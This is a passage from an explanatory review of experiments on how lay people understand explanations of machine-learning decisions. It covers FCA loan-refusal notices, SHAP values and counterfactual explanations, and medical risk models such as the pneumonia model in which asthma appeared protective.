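The all-data notice might also have made people more suspicious in general. They didn't challenge the correct refusal more often, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. That applicant had four debt collections and had used nearly all of her credit, so even a suspicious reader would probably have accepted the decision.

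Readers could also disagree about which refusals were wrong. The researchers labelled a decision as incorrect if it differed from their own prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. The applicant with the £280,000 income had missed a payment, used 80% of her card limit and paid off 2% of what she owed, so a cautious reader could fully understand the notice and still agree with the lender.

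### Knowing more and feeling surer

After the five decisions, participants saw the correct refusal again and answered questions about it. They also rated the information they had received.

| | All data | Features | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Knew how the lender used the algorithm | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
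| Would feel confident disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The gain of 16 to 18 points is the clearest benefit of feature information in the experiment. The FCA annex shows that this was a what-if question. People had to choose which of four changes would be most likely to get the application accepted if everything else stayed the same. This is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. But the question was easy for anyone who had a notice about the model, because that notice listed only debt collections and only one of the four answers mentioned them. Even with the all-data notice, two-thirds of people got it right, presumably because four debt collections stand out against an average of 0.1.

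People did worst on the question about how the lender used the algorithm, although every notice explained that the tool only helps staff find risky applications. The rule notice may have confused people because it stated that the tool would not reject anyone on its own, but then printed a rule ending in "Reject the application".

A third question, about the direction of a feature's effect, is hard to use because the main research note and the annex describe it differently. According to the note, 86% of the all-data group knew that fewer debt collections help, but the annex prints a question about annual income.

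The research note describes confidence as confidence in one's ability to judge or challenge decisions, but the survey question was how confident people would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could feel confident objecting and still doubt their own judgement. The more telling result is that people with the rule notice were 16 points more likely to feel they had enough information, yet they missed the most errors.

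*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, also found that people wanted more detail. In early 2024, 280 participants rated explanations of credit risk predictions. Across three types of explanation, they judged an explanation sufficiently detailed about 35% of the time if it mentioned one feature, 50% if it mentioned two and 60% if it mentioned three. They also rated plain lists of reasons easier to understand with each added feature. The researchers didn't test whether participants understood the explanations. The FCA experiment suggests that a lender should not take such ratings as evidence that more detail helps applicants find mistakes.

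### How far the FCA result reaches

The FCA's model was a small decision tree that used between one and four features for each applicant. A real credit model may use dozens, and its features interact. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that a notice about such a model could be longer than the study's all-data notice, and that the small advantage in spotting wrong data might then disappear or reverse.

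The notices were tables of words, not SHAP charts. They gave no amounts, so the experiment can't show whether people would misread a value such as −20. Every group received an explanation, because the researchers thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision with no information. The results therefore show which notices worked better than others, but not whether any worked better than a refusal with no explanation.

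The task was probably easier than real life in one way, because participants could compare the notice with a correct profile on the screen. Real applicants must rely on memory and may not know what a credit agency holds about them. However, they have more at stake than a small payment.

The experiment also did not measure how well people could plan. The rule for the applicant with the £280,000 income applied only to people using more than 78% of their card limit, and she was using 80%. She could therefore see from the rule notice that a slight reduction would take her outside the rule that had rejected her. That is far more useful than learning that card use was "important", but the experiment did not capture this advantage because participants could only accept or challenge the decision.

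Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment. An earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), which the paper cites, also found that extra information about a model made its mistakes harder to detect. This gives the general result some support, but the estimate of the effect's size comes from one experiment with one set of cases.

### When people have to use what they learned

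The most relevant study of SHAP itself is an older one, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021). It tested whether SHAP values give people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand how something works better than they do. Psychologists had already found this illusion with everyday devices and natural phenomena. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered the rating after trying to explain how the thing worked.

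Participants played private lenders on a website where people request loans. They saw a table of 16 requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest with seven features. Red cells marked feature values that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked those that lowered it. Larger SHAP values had stronger colours, and participants could point at a cell to see the exact value. They could also load more requests, or invent one and see its prediction.

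Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part with a moderator present. Another 107, all with degrees, took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

| When they gave the rating | With a moderator (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
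| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test asked people to place six new requests in the correct one of five risk bands, and twice to choose the riskiest or safest of three requests. Guessing would give an average of 1.86 correct answers out of 8. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so after several minutes with the SHAP values, people answered only about one more question correctly than they would have by guessing. When they chose the wrong risk band, it was often close to the right one. Their answers were on average 1.1 to 1.2 bands off, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

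The online group's final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any SHAP values, but some of the fall may be a normal reaction to a bad mark. The moderated group provides better evidence of an illusion, because their ratings fell significantly after they explained the model in writing and before they saw any results. The online group also wrote an explanation but spent less time on it, and their ratings hardly changed at that stage. An applicant reading a letter at home is more like the online group, since nobody will ask her to explain the letter or tell her she has misread it.

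The study can't show that SHAP values were useless, because everyone who took the test had seen them. People who had seen only the predictions might have done worse. The test was also hard, since each SHAP value helps explain a single prediction and participants had to work out how the model makes predictions in general.

All six participants who thought aloud realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some assumed that a feature's effect must run in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. When a SHAP value contradicted their expectations, they tended to remember it as an anecdote, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, and missed that another feature also mattered.

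Two later experiments support the broader finding. In the FCA experiment, the people who felt best informed noticed the fewest errors. In the chart comparison by Kaufman and colleagues, self-reported and measured comprehension were only weakly related. Neither study asked people to rate their understanding before and after a test, so the evidence for the size of the fall still comes only from the two 2021 groups.

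### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* studied over-reading using predictions of chronic disease. One chart used bars to show how much a model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether a high value raised or lowered the risk. When participants judged a statement about what the chart did show, 68% were right. They also judged statements that the chart gave no basis for judging, such as that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct response to these was "cannot infer".

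Across all the explanations in the study, "cannot infer" was the correct answer for four of each person's eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average, so they gave a definite answer to at least half of those four. With the bar chart, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

The models were simple enough to confirm that the explanations were exactly true of them, so unfaithful explanations can't have caused the mistake. People may have filled gaps in the explanations with what they already knew, such as that a higher body mass index raises the risk of disease. They are likely to make the same mistake about credit, since most people have firm ideas about what lenders like. Survey habits may also have contributed, because people expect a true-or-false statement to be one or the other.

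A SHAP chart for one applicant shows direction, so it would prevent this error. But the refused applicant in the eight-row loan table could read her chart correctly and still conclude from the −20 for card use that using her card less would raise her score by 20 points, or that card use lowers every applicant's score by 20 points.

Some such guesses are useful. In the FCA experiment, some readers of the all-data notice objected that the model had ignored income. The notice didn't tell them this, but they correctly inferred it from the refusal of someone with an enormous income. A lender that trained people to draw no conclusions beyond the text might also stop them from raising useful objections like this.

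### Other financial decisions

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people ran a virtual lemonade stand with real money at stake and could use an algorithm's advice. Fewer people used the algorithm after it failed, but the drop was smaller when explanations mentioned its features or accuracy. Explanations also increased the amount people would pay for the advice. These results measure whether people used and valued the advice, not whether they understood it. Staying with an algorithm after one bad result is sensible only if its advice is usually good.

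Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, studied automated advice on life insurance in France. European law requires sellers to explain a recommendation based on the client's characteristics, so that the client can make an informed decision. Unlike the FCA experiment, this study included people who received no explanation. Compared with no explanation, feature-based explanations improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance, and more conversational versions increased trust, sometimes to the client's detriment. Choosing an investment such as life insurance is different from contesting a credit refusal, so the result doesn't carry over directly to credit. It does show that an explanation can meet a legal requirement without achieving the law's purpose.

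In the newest loan study, *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) interviewed only seven people, recruited through neighbours and friends, after each had tried ten applications on a simulated loan system. The system used SHAP to find the important features and a language model to describe them. Sunny warns against generalising from the findings, and two of the seven were data science students, but the interviews contain some useful questions for designers. One participant understood that income counted more than sex but was "not sure how much the weight is". Another couldn't tell whether a confidence score referred to the decision or to the explanation.

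A third participant found that the system approved an income of 30,000 but rejected one of 25,000. Sunny treats this as inconsistent handling of similar people. The two incomes may just have fallen on either side of the cut-off, but the explanation evidently didn't make that clear. The participant learned more about the boundary from changing the income than from reading which features mattered.

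### Naming the factor, predicting the model and spotting errors

These studies set people three different tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

People can name the main factor just by finding it in the explanation. Feature information helps them do this, and the FCA found a gain of 16 to 18 points. It would help less in a case like the eight-row loan table, where a missed payment and high card use have equal SHAP values, so neither is the single main factor.

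To predict a model's decision, people must apply what they have learned to a case that the explanation doesn't cover. With the FCA's one-feature rule, this was hardly harder than naming the factor. With seven interacting features, Chromik's participants did little better than guessing, even though they could look up every SHAP value. A lender therefore can't assume that applicants who correctly repeat the reasons for a refusal know how changing something would affect the decision.

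To spot errors, applicants need knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. They can spot wrong data by comparing a short list of the values used with what they know of their own history. To spot flawed logic, they need an independent idea of what a sensible lender would consider. Showing them the model's rule doesn't provide this, and in the FCA experiment it made people less likely to use the idea they already had.

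A notice that listed everything the lender knew about the applicant, and marked whether the model had used each item, could serve all three purposes better than any the FCA tested. One row might read "Annual income: £280,000 (average £43,166). Not used in this decision." The applicant would no longer have to notice that income was missing. We don't know whether she would then challenge the refusal, but adding one more group to an experiment would test this.

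In the FCA experiment, about half of the participants who read even the best notice accepted the refusal that didn't take income into account, although they were paid to get it right and knew the algorithm could be wrong. Lenders and regulators therefore can't rely on applicants to spot bad logic, particularly since each applicant sees only one decision.

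## What people understand from counterfactual explanations

Researchers usually test whether people learn anything general about a model from counterfactuals by taking the explanations away and asking people to predict the model's decisions in new cases. They also ask how much people liked the explanations, and the two results can differ sharply. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated insulin app in which contrastive explanations made people feel they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no more accurately than people who had seen no explanation. They also tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

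### "If" against "because"

The simplest alternative to a counterfactual is a sentence with "because". "Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach" and "Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach" mention the same feature. Psychologists call a "because" sentence a causal explanation, although writing one doesn't require a causal model.

People seem to process counterfactual and causal explanations differently. In eye-tracking research that Warren and colleagues cite, listeners looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual but only one when they heard a "because" sentence. A counterfactual apparently makes people imagine both what happened and the alternative, so it might teach them more, but it also takes more effort.

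Warren and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on 127 people using an imaginary app, SafeLimit. The app predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving from five features: weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time, and whether the person has eaten. Participants guessed the app's prediction in 40 cases. After each guess, they saw the right answer with a counterfactual, a "because" sentence or no explanation. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

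| Explanation | Correct answers, both rounds | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" sentence | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points over no explanation, and their 2-point lead over "because" sentences could be due to chance. The differences in satisfaction and trust were much larger. People who read "because" sentences gave lower ratings than people who read no explanation, although this difference was not significant. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what people had learned.

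*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four further experiments comparing the two kinds of sentence. The abstract reports 731 participants, but the groups add up to 720. About half the participants used SafeLimit, and the rest used ChemSafe, an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The researchers made ChemSafe by renaming SafeLimit's features (units of alcohol became pH, for example), so the two apps followed the same logic, but participants could not use what they knew about drinking to predict ChemSafe's decisions.

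In each experiment, people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then judged 16 new cases on their own. In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" sentences but predicted no better after reading them. On average, they were right in 66% of the alcohol cases and 56% of the chemical cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

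The gap between the two apps suggests that much of people's success with SafeLimit came from what they already knew about alcohol. When the same logic appeared under unfamiliar names, people learned very little from the explanations. However, the researchers made the test hard by picking cases close to the limit, and people might have done better with clearer ones.

### Deciding for oneself

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined themselves in each new case and said whether they would drive or handle the chemical. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the app, which was always right. This time, people who had read counterfactuals did slightly better than those who had read "because" sentences. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are especially useful for planning one's own actions, which is what a refused applicant has to do.

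The counterfactual group was right more often when it was safe to go ahead, by about 15 percentage points (the midpoint of the paper's confidence interval), but less often when it was unsafe, by about 8 points.

Celar and Byrne think that people learn more from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. The counterfactual mentions it when a driver is under the limit ("would have been over the limit"), and the "because" sentence mentions it when a driver is over the limit. If Celar and Byrne are right, counterfactuals may be least instructive for the people most likely to receive them, because a refused applicant's counterfactual describes an approval. She might learn more about the model from "We refused your application because your card use was high."

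But there may be a simpler explanation. People who had read counterfactuals were more willing than the "because" group to drive or handle the chemical, whether the person in the case was under or over the limit. This counts as better judgement in the first case and worse in the second. The overall gain of 3 or 4 points treats being too cautious and being too willing as equally serious errors, but driving while over the limit is far more dangerous than needlessly taking a taxi.

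The last two experiments reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. In new alcohol cases, people agreed with the reversed app only 42–43% of the time, even when the researchers had asked them to predict its decisions. With chemicals, the figure was 52–53%. Neither kind of explanation had an advantage. After seeing 16 SafeLimit decisions that contradicted common sense, people still expected its decisions to match common sense, and they were more confident than people who used ChemSafe.

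Participants rated the reversed alcohol explanations as much less helpful than the chemical ones, so they had evidently noticed that something was wrong. Noticing such problems is useful for challenging a bad decision. But for the same reason, applicants with firm ideas about what lenders like may keep those ideas after reading a true explanation of an odd model, such as one that favours people without a checking account.

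### Categories, numbers and ranges

Some features are easier to learn about than others. In the second round of Warren and colleagues' experiment, people judged each case with one particular feature in mind. They were more accurate when that feature was the person's sex or whether their stomach was full or empty than when it was weight or drinking time. Accuracy improved between the two rounds for the two categorical features but not for the three numeric ones.

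The improvement also occurred in the group without explanations, so counterfactuals did not cause it. The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. In the materials, drinking time had 60 values and weight had 36, while sex and stomach had two each.

Warren and colleagues suggest that applicants may find it easier to understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. But the applicant then doesn't know what counts as good. A notice could give both the category and the number, as in "low card use (below 40% of your limit)".

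That wording also gives a range, and Röber and colleagues tested whether ranges help. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Each group saw the model's predictions with either no explanation, feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of the group without explanations.

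The paper calls this clear evidence that intervals are superior, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Compared with no explanation, intervals narrowly reached significance and single points narrowly missed it (p = 0.079). The experiment therefore supports intervals over no explanation, but doesn't show that they are better than single points.

Estimating a house's price is also different from understanding the model. People could see the model's prediction, which was usually better than their own, so moving towards it would have improved their answers. When they later had to predict the model's output for new houses, the explanation groups did no better than the group without explanations. The interval group chose more often to delegate the decision to the model, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Intervals may have encouraged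 people to rely on a good model without teaching them how it worked.

The house-price task also couldn't show whether ranges make advice easier to follow, because participants had nothing to change.

### How many to show

Methods such as DiCE return several counterfactuals at once. *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, by Tompkins, Singh and Miller, tests whether seeing several helps people understand the model. The 208 participants acted as loan officers and studied eight applicants from FICO's home-credit data, each with 23 features and the model's decision. Different groups saw zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals per applicant.

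Participants then predicted the model's decisions for eight new applicants and picked the features whose change would matter most. A participant's feature score is the sum of eight averages, one per applicant, of the model's weights for the features they picked.

| Counterfactuals shown | Correct predictions (out of 8) | Feature score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.64 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 5.60 | 3.74 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 3.89 |
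| 4 | 5.63 | 3.08 |
| 8 | 5.50 | 2.35 |

The differences in predictions were not significant. One or two counterfactuals clearly helped people pick important features, but people who saw eight did no better than people who saw none. Tompkins and colleagues recommend showing two, although two were not significantly better than one on either measure.

The scoring may exaggerate the harm done by long lists. Someone who sees many features change may pick many of them, which lowers the average weight even if the picks include all the most important features. However, 61% of participants who saw eight counterfactuals wanted fewer.

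The researchers also varied whether the counterfactuals for an applicant changed different features or mostly the same ones. This affected neither understanding nor trust. The result counts against the claim that variety helps people understand a model, but not against using variety to help people act. An applicant who can't earn more may need an option that doesn't depend on income, even if it teaches her nothing new about the lender's model.

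The evidence on how many counterfactuals to show is mixed. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people explored either one or several counterfactuals for a loan application. Those given several understood more, by both objective and self-reported measures, and were more satisfied. A lender could reasonably compromise by putting one or two counterfactuals in the letter and offering more on request.

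### Close, plausible or guided by the user

Developers also have to choose between the counterfactual closest to the applicant's data and a more plausible one, which looks more like a real case. In an experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), cited in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

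The abstract setting probably favoured counterfactuals close to the original case. A small change makes it easier to see what a feature does, and people who know nothing about a subject can't tell whether an example is realistic. A loan applicant can recognise a suggestion that no real person could follow, and she will probably dismiss it even if it might help her understand the model.

Another option is to let people say which changes they would accept. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) compared two methods that allow this, DiCE and their own UFCE, in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*. Participants played a game in which they fed an alien leaves from five plants, three of which affected its health. They chose how many leaves of each plant to allow, and each leaf used up part of a limited budget. If the diet didn't work, players in the explanation groups could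 press a help button for suggestions from UFCE or DiCE. A control group got no explanations.

The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants. Both explanation groups were better than the control group at identifying the plants that mattered, and did not differ from each other. In the game, UFCE users scored highest, followed by DiCE users and then the control group. DiCE users more often changed the two plants that didn't matter. UFCE users rated their suggestions as more actionable than DiCE users did (3.85 versus 3.39 out of 5).

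The higher game score is weak evidence of better understanding. A player could raise the score by copying a good suggestion, and the UFCE group relied on suggestions more. A loan applicant may only need to follow good advice, so UFCE's advantage could still matter in practice. The comparison doesn't show whether user guidance itself helps, because both methods let players set limits. It also rests on groups of only 20 and 26 people.

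### More control with the same information

Several earlier experiments compared interactive explanations with fixed ones. Kölmel and colleagues point out that the interactive version often also gave people more information, which might explain any benefit. In their 2026 laboratory trial, every participant could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked.

The participants were 64 students of technical and engineering subjects. They spent 30 minutes working out how a model used five features, labelled A to E, that had no real-world meaning. One group used fixed settings, another used settings that the program varied at random, and a third had sliders that made a feature more or less likely to change or excluded it.

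| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases opened plus sets of counterfactuals generated) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with sliders explored twice as much as people with fixed settings and found the task more demanding and frustrating, but they understood the model no better. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly either. The slider group excluded features a third of the times they could, perhaps to simplify the task.

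The group with the least control felt it understood the model best, but its test results were about the same as the other groups'. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as a possible illusion of explanatory depth. Another possible explanation is that people who struggle with sliders become more aware of what they don't know.

This result doesn't count against sliders for loan applicants, because the participants had no reason to prefer changing A to changing B, whereas an applicant knows that she can pay down her card but can't change her age. She can get usable advice by excluding features she can't change. The trial was also small and fairly easy, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that a lender should start with a sensible answer rather than expect applicants to find one by adjusting five controls.

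### The closest change and the preferred one

Most search methods are based on the assumption that people want the smallest change. Choudhury and colleagues tested that assumption with imaginary credit refusals. In a pilot, 20 participants chose between two counterfactuals in each of 20 cases and preferred the closer one 63.81% of the time.

The 64% figure covers only pairs in which ordinary distance and the researchers' own estimate of effort favoured different options, so it doesn't mean that people prefer the closest counterfactual in 64% of all refusals. In these pairs, ordinary distance predicted people's choices better than chance and much better than the effort estimate, which used the same weights for everyone and matched only 36.29% of choices.

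The guess failed partly because people disagreed about what was hard. One participant ranked improving a credit score as the second-easiest of five changes, and another ranked it as the hardest. In their main study, the researchers therefore estimated a separate set of costs for each of 41 people, using

cost = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ is the applicant's current value for a feature, x′ᵢ is the suggested value, rangeᵢ is the span of possible values, and wᵢ is how hard the applicant finds the feature to change. If all the weights are 1, the formula gives ordinary distance.

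Suppose one suggestion is to raise a credit score by 55 points, a tenth of its range, and another is to raise income by 15% of its range. The credit-score change is closer to the applicant's current situation, with a distance of 0.10 compared with 0.15. If the applicant finds credit scores twice as hard to change as income, its weighted distance is 0.20, and the income change becomes the better suggestion.

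To estimate each person's weights, the researchers had them choose between two counterfactuals in 25 cases. In a later session with 15 new cases, participants chose between the closest counterfactual and one selected to suit their own weights. On average, they chose the personal one 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 participants preferred the closest one in most cases. This is the most reliable result in the paper because participants made these choices after the weights were set.

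People also had limits on how much they would change. The interviewers gradually increased a suggested change until the participant rejected it or switched to the alternative. One participant ruled out raising income by more than 20%, because that would mean changing jobs. Another would not aim for a credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. People showed no preference for round numbers, choosing the rounded version 50.64% of the time.

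Choudhury and colleagues then combined the limits and the weights in a model that first discards unacceptable changes and then picks the one that would burden the person least. It predicted people's choices correctly in 27 of 32 cases (84.37%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 67% and 95%. The researchers also built the model from the same study, and they acknowledge that it may fit these participants better than others.

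The 84.37% and 63.81% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different people and differently selected cases. The 80.2% result still shows that it matters how difficult a change is for the individual. A lender could hardly interview every refused applicant for an hour, but it could ask which changes are impossible for them and how far they could go on the rest. Choudhury and colleagues suggest building such limits into the search for counterfactuals.

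### Quality scores and people's ratings

Researchers who propose a new way to find counterfactuals usually evaluate it with computed scores rather than user tests. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 21% included any user test and only about 7% tested specific properties of the method.

In March 2026, Liedeker and colleagues compared seven standard metrics for counterfactual explanations with ratings from 167 people. The metrics included the number of changed features, the distance from the original case and the distance from real cases in the training data. Participants rated how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying the explanations were. The study used 85 counterfactuals from models that predicted whether a mushroom is edible, a person's level of obesity and whether a patient has heart disease.

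Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. This score doesn't measure people's trust, but compares how close the changed case is to real cases with the new result and to cases with other results. Its correlation with the rating was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six scores had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

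The pattern also varied by subject. According to the researchers, people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. For heart disease, no score was significantly related to the ratings. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features, although most methods try to change as few as possible.

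Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven scores. Most predictions were less accurate than guessing the average rating for every counterfactual, and adding scores often made them worse. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could detect strong relationships but might have missed moderate ones.

Raters agreed poorly with each other, which limits how well any score could match their ratings. If people want different things, as they did over credit, no single score will suit them all.

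A score can be useful even if it correlates weakly with ratings, because ratings measure what people like. The experiment by Kuhl and colleagues suggests that closeness can help people learn. It also matters to an applicant whether a change would really reverse the decision, however she rates the explanation. But a good distance score isn't evidence that people will find an explanation clear or satisfying.

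### After an approval and after a refusal

People want counterfactuals more after some decisions than others. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), 960 people chose between pairs of explanations for a lender's decision to approve or refuse a loan for a laptop or a home. One explanation in each pair was a counterfactual and the other ranked the most important features.

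After an approval, people clearly preferred the rankings for both kinds of loan. After a refusal, their preferences did not differ significantly between the formats. An earlier study by the same researchers, with 216 people, also found no significant difference for loan refusals, but people preferred a simple ranking for targeted advertising. The evidence therefore shows that a refusal removes the preference for rankings over counterfactuals, but it does not show that refused applicants prefer counterfactuals.

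Ramon and colleagues attribute the difference to a general preference for positive information. After a refusal, a counterfactual describes how to get the loan, but after an approval it describes how the applicant could have lost it. An approved applicant also needs less advice, though she might still benefit from knowing how close she came to a refusal, particularly if she plans to borrow again. In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, people seemed to learn the most from explanations that mentioned the bad outcome, so the counterfactuals people like least may be among the more instructive.

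The study also suggests that people will accept some detail. They generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three, and specific features to broad categories. This is consistent with the complaints about eight counterfactuals, because six facts in one explanation are easier to take in than eight alternative versions of an application.

All these choices were about a fictional consumer's loan. The researchers asked participants which explanation the consumer would prefer, assuming people would project their own preferences. They did not measure whether anyone understood the explanations or would have acted on them, and they call for field experiments.

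### From advice to a second application

None of these experiments followed real applicants who received a counterfactual, tried to act on it and applied again. The alien game came closest, since players could try a suggestion and see the result, but changing a diet took them a few seconds. Paying down credit card debt can take a year, and someone who prefers that suggestion in an interview may give up on it after a month.

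A lender could test this by randomly sending some refused applicants the usual reasons and others the same reasons plus a counterfactual. A year later, it could compare how many in each group had made the suggested change, reapplied and got a loan. It would also have to check whether the new borrowers were repaying, because advice that helps people get loans they can't afford would harm them. The lender wouldn't know what happened to applicants who went to a competitor, but a credit bureau could supply much of that information.

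## What patients understand from explained risk predictions

A refused loan applicant who raises her score above the cut-off gets the loan, because the lender decides by the score. But a lower predicted risk helps a patient only if she has also become less likely to get the disease. She can't learn from SHAP values or counterfactuals whether changing a feature would have that effect, because they only show how features affect the prediction.

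Patients can also change fewer of the features behind their predictions. Of the fifteen features in QCancer's formula for cancers of the stomach and gullet, only smoking and body mass index are obvious ones to change by living differently. The others are age, sex, two long-term illnesses and nine symptoms or findings, such as difficulty swallowing and anaemia.

### How asthma came to look protective

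In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and because of that care, they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

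Patients can draw dangerous conclusions from accurate explanations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, 20% would die without intensive care, but receiving it reduces this to 6%. A model trained on the hospital's records learns the 6% rate. For a patient who is average in other ways, a SHAP chart would show asthma lowering her risk by 5 percentage points. A counterfactual would read, "Without asthma, your predicted risk would have been 11%." Both explanations are true of the model and fit the records. But a patient who concludes that asthma protects her may stay at home, where her risk is 20%. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would withhold the intensive care that had lowered the death rate among patients with asthma.

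The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still rejected them for use on patients. It could have corrected the asthma problem, but it could not see what similar patterns the networks contained.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable additive model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. A counterfactual search could therefore lower a patient's predicted risk by removing her test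 result from the input.

An expert can remove the asthma term from such a model or redraw it. Removing it only partly corrects the prediction. In the invented example, the patient's predicted risk would rise from 6% to 11%, still far below the 20% she faces at home, because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. A full correction requires medical knowledge from outside the data. Doctors can recognise the asthma pattern as absurd because they have this knowledge, which most patients lack.

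### Predictions that turn into health tips

Recent medical papers sometimes encourage the same mistake. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* describes a high-risk patient whom the model would classify as low-risk if their LDL cholesterol and ST depression fell. ST depression is a dip in the heart's electrical trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The paper suggests that doctors and patients could discuss these changes as goals, if they are medically possible. Lowering LDL is a sensible goal because clinical trials have shown that it prevents heart attacks. ST depression makes little sense as a target because it is a sign of the problem, but the counterfactual lists both values in the same way.

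Loose wording can mislead patients too. *An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction* describes one patient's SHAP chart, in which age and blood pressure lowered the predicted risk, and calls them "protective factors". For blood pressure, this most likely means that the patient's reading was better than the reference, since blood pressure itself doesn't protect against heart disease. But a patient who sees "blood pressure: protective" on a chart may think she can stop taking her tablets.

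*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a 2026 review, warns that SHAP describes a particular model and does not identify causes. In one study it covers, 87.7% of patients whose inflamed gallbladder had become gangrenous had low potassium or sodium, compared with 48.1% of other patients, and SHAP ranked this as an important predictor. The low readings may reflect how ill the patients already were, what treatment they had received or when the hospital took the blood. If so, correcting the potassium or sodium would not help the gallbladder.

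Questionnaires can count a patient's misreading in the explanation's favour. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists statements that researchers have asked people to rate, including "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". A patient who had wrongly concluded from a chart that asthma prevents death from pneumonia would presumably agree with this statement.

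Causal models can help ensure that people can act on a counterfactual, and *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) recommends them for this purpose. A simpler precaution is to list the facts the model used separately from the treatments or habits that trials have shown to reduce the risk. The second list comes from medical research and doesn't depend on which model the hospital uses.

### Reading the risk itself

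Patients have to understand a risk before they can understand what contributed to it. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) cites a finding that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. Education doesn't reliably solve this, since many highly educated people also struggle with medical statistics.

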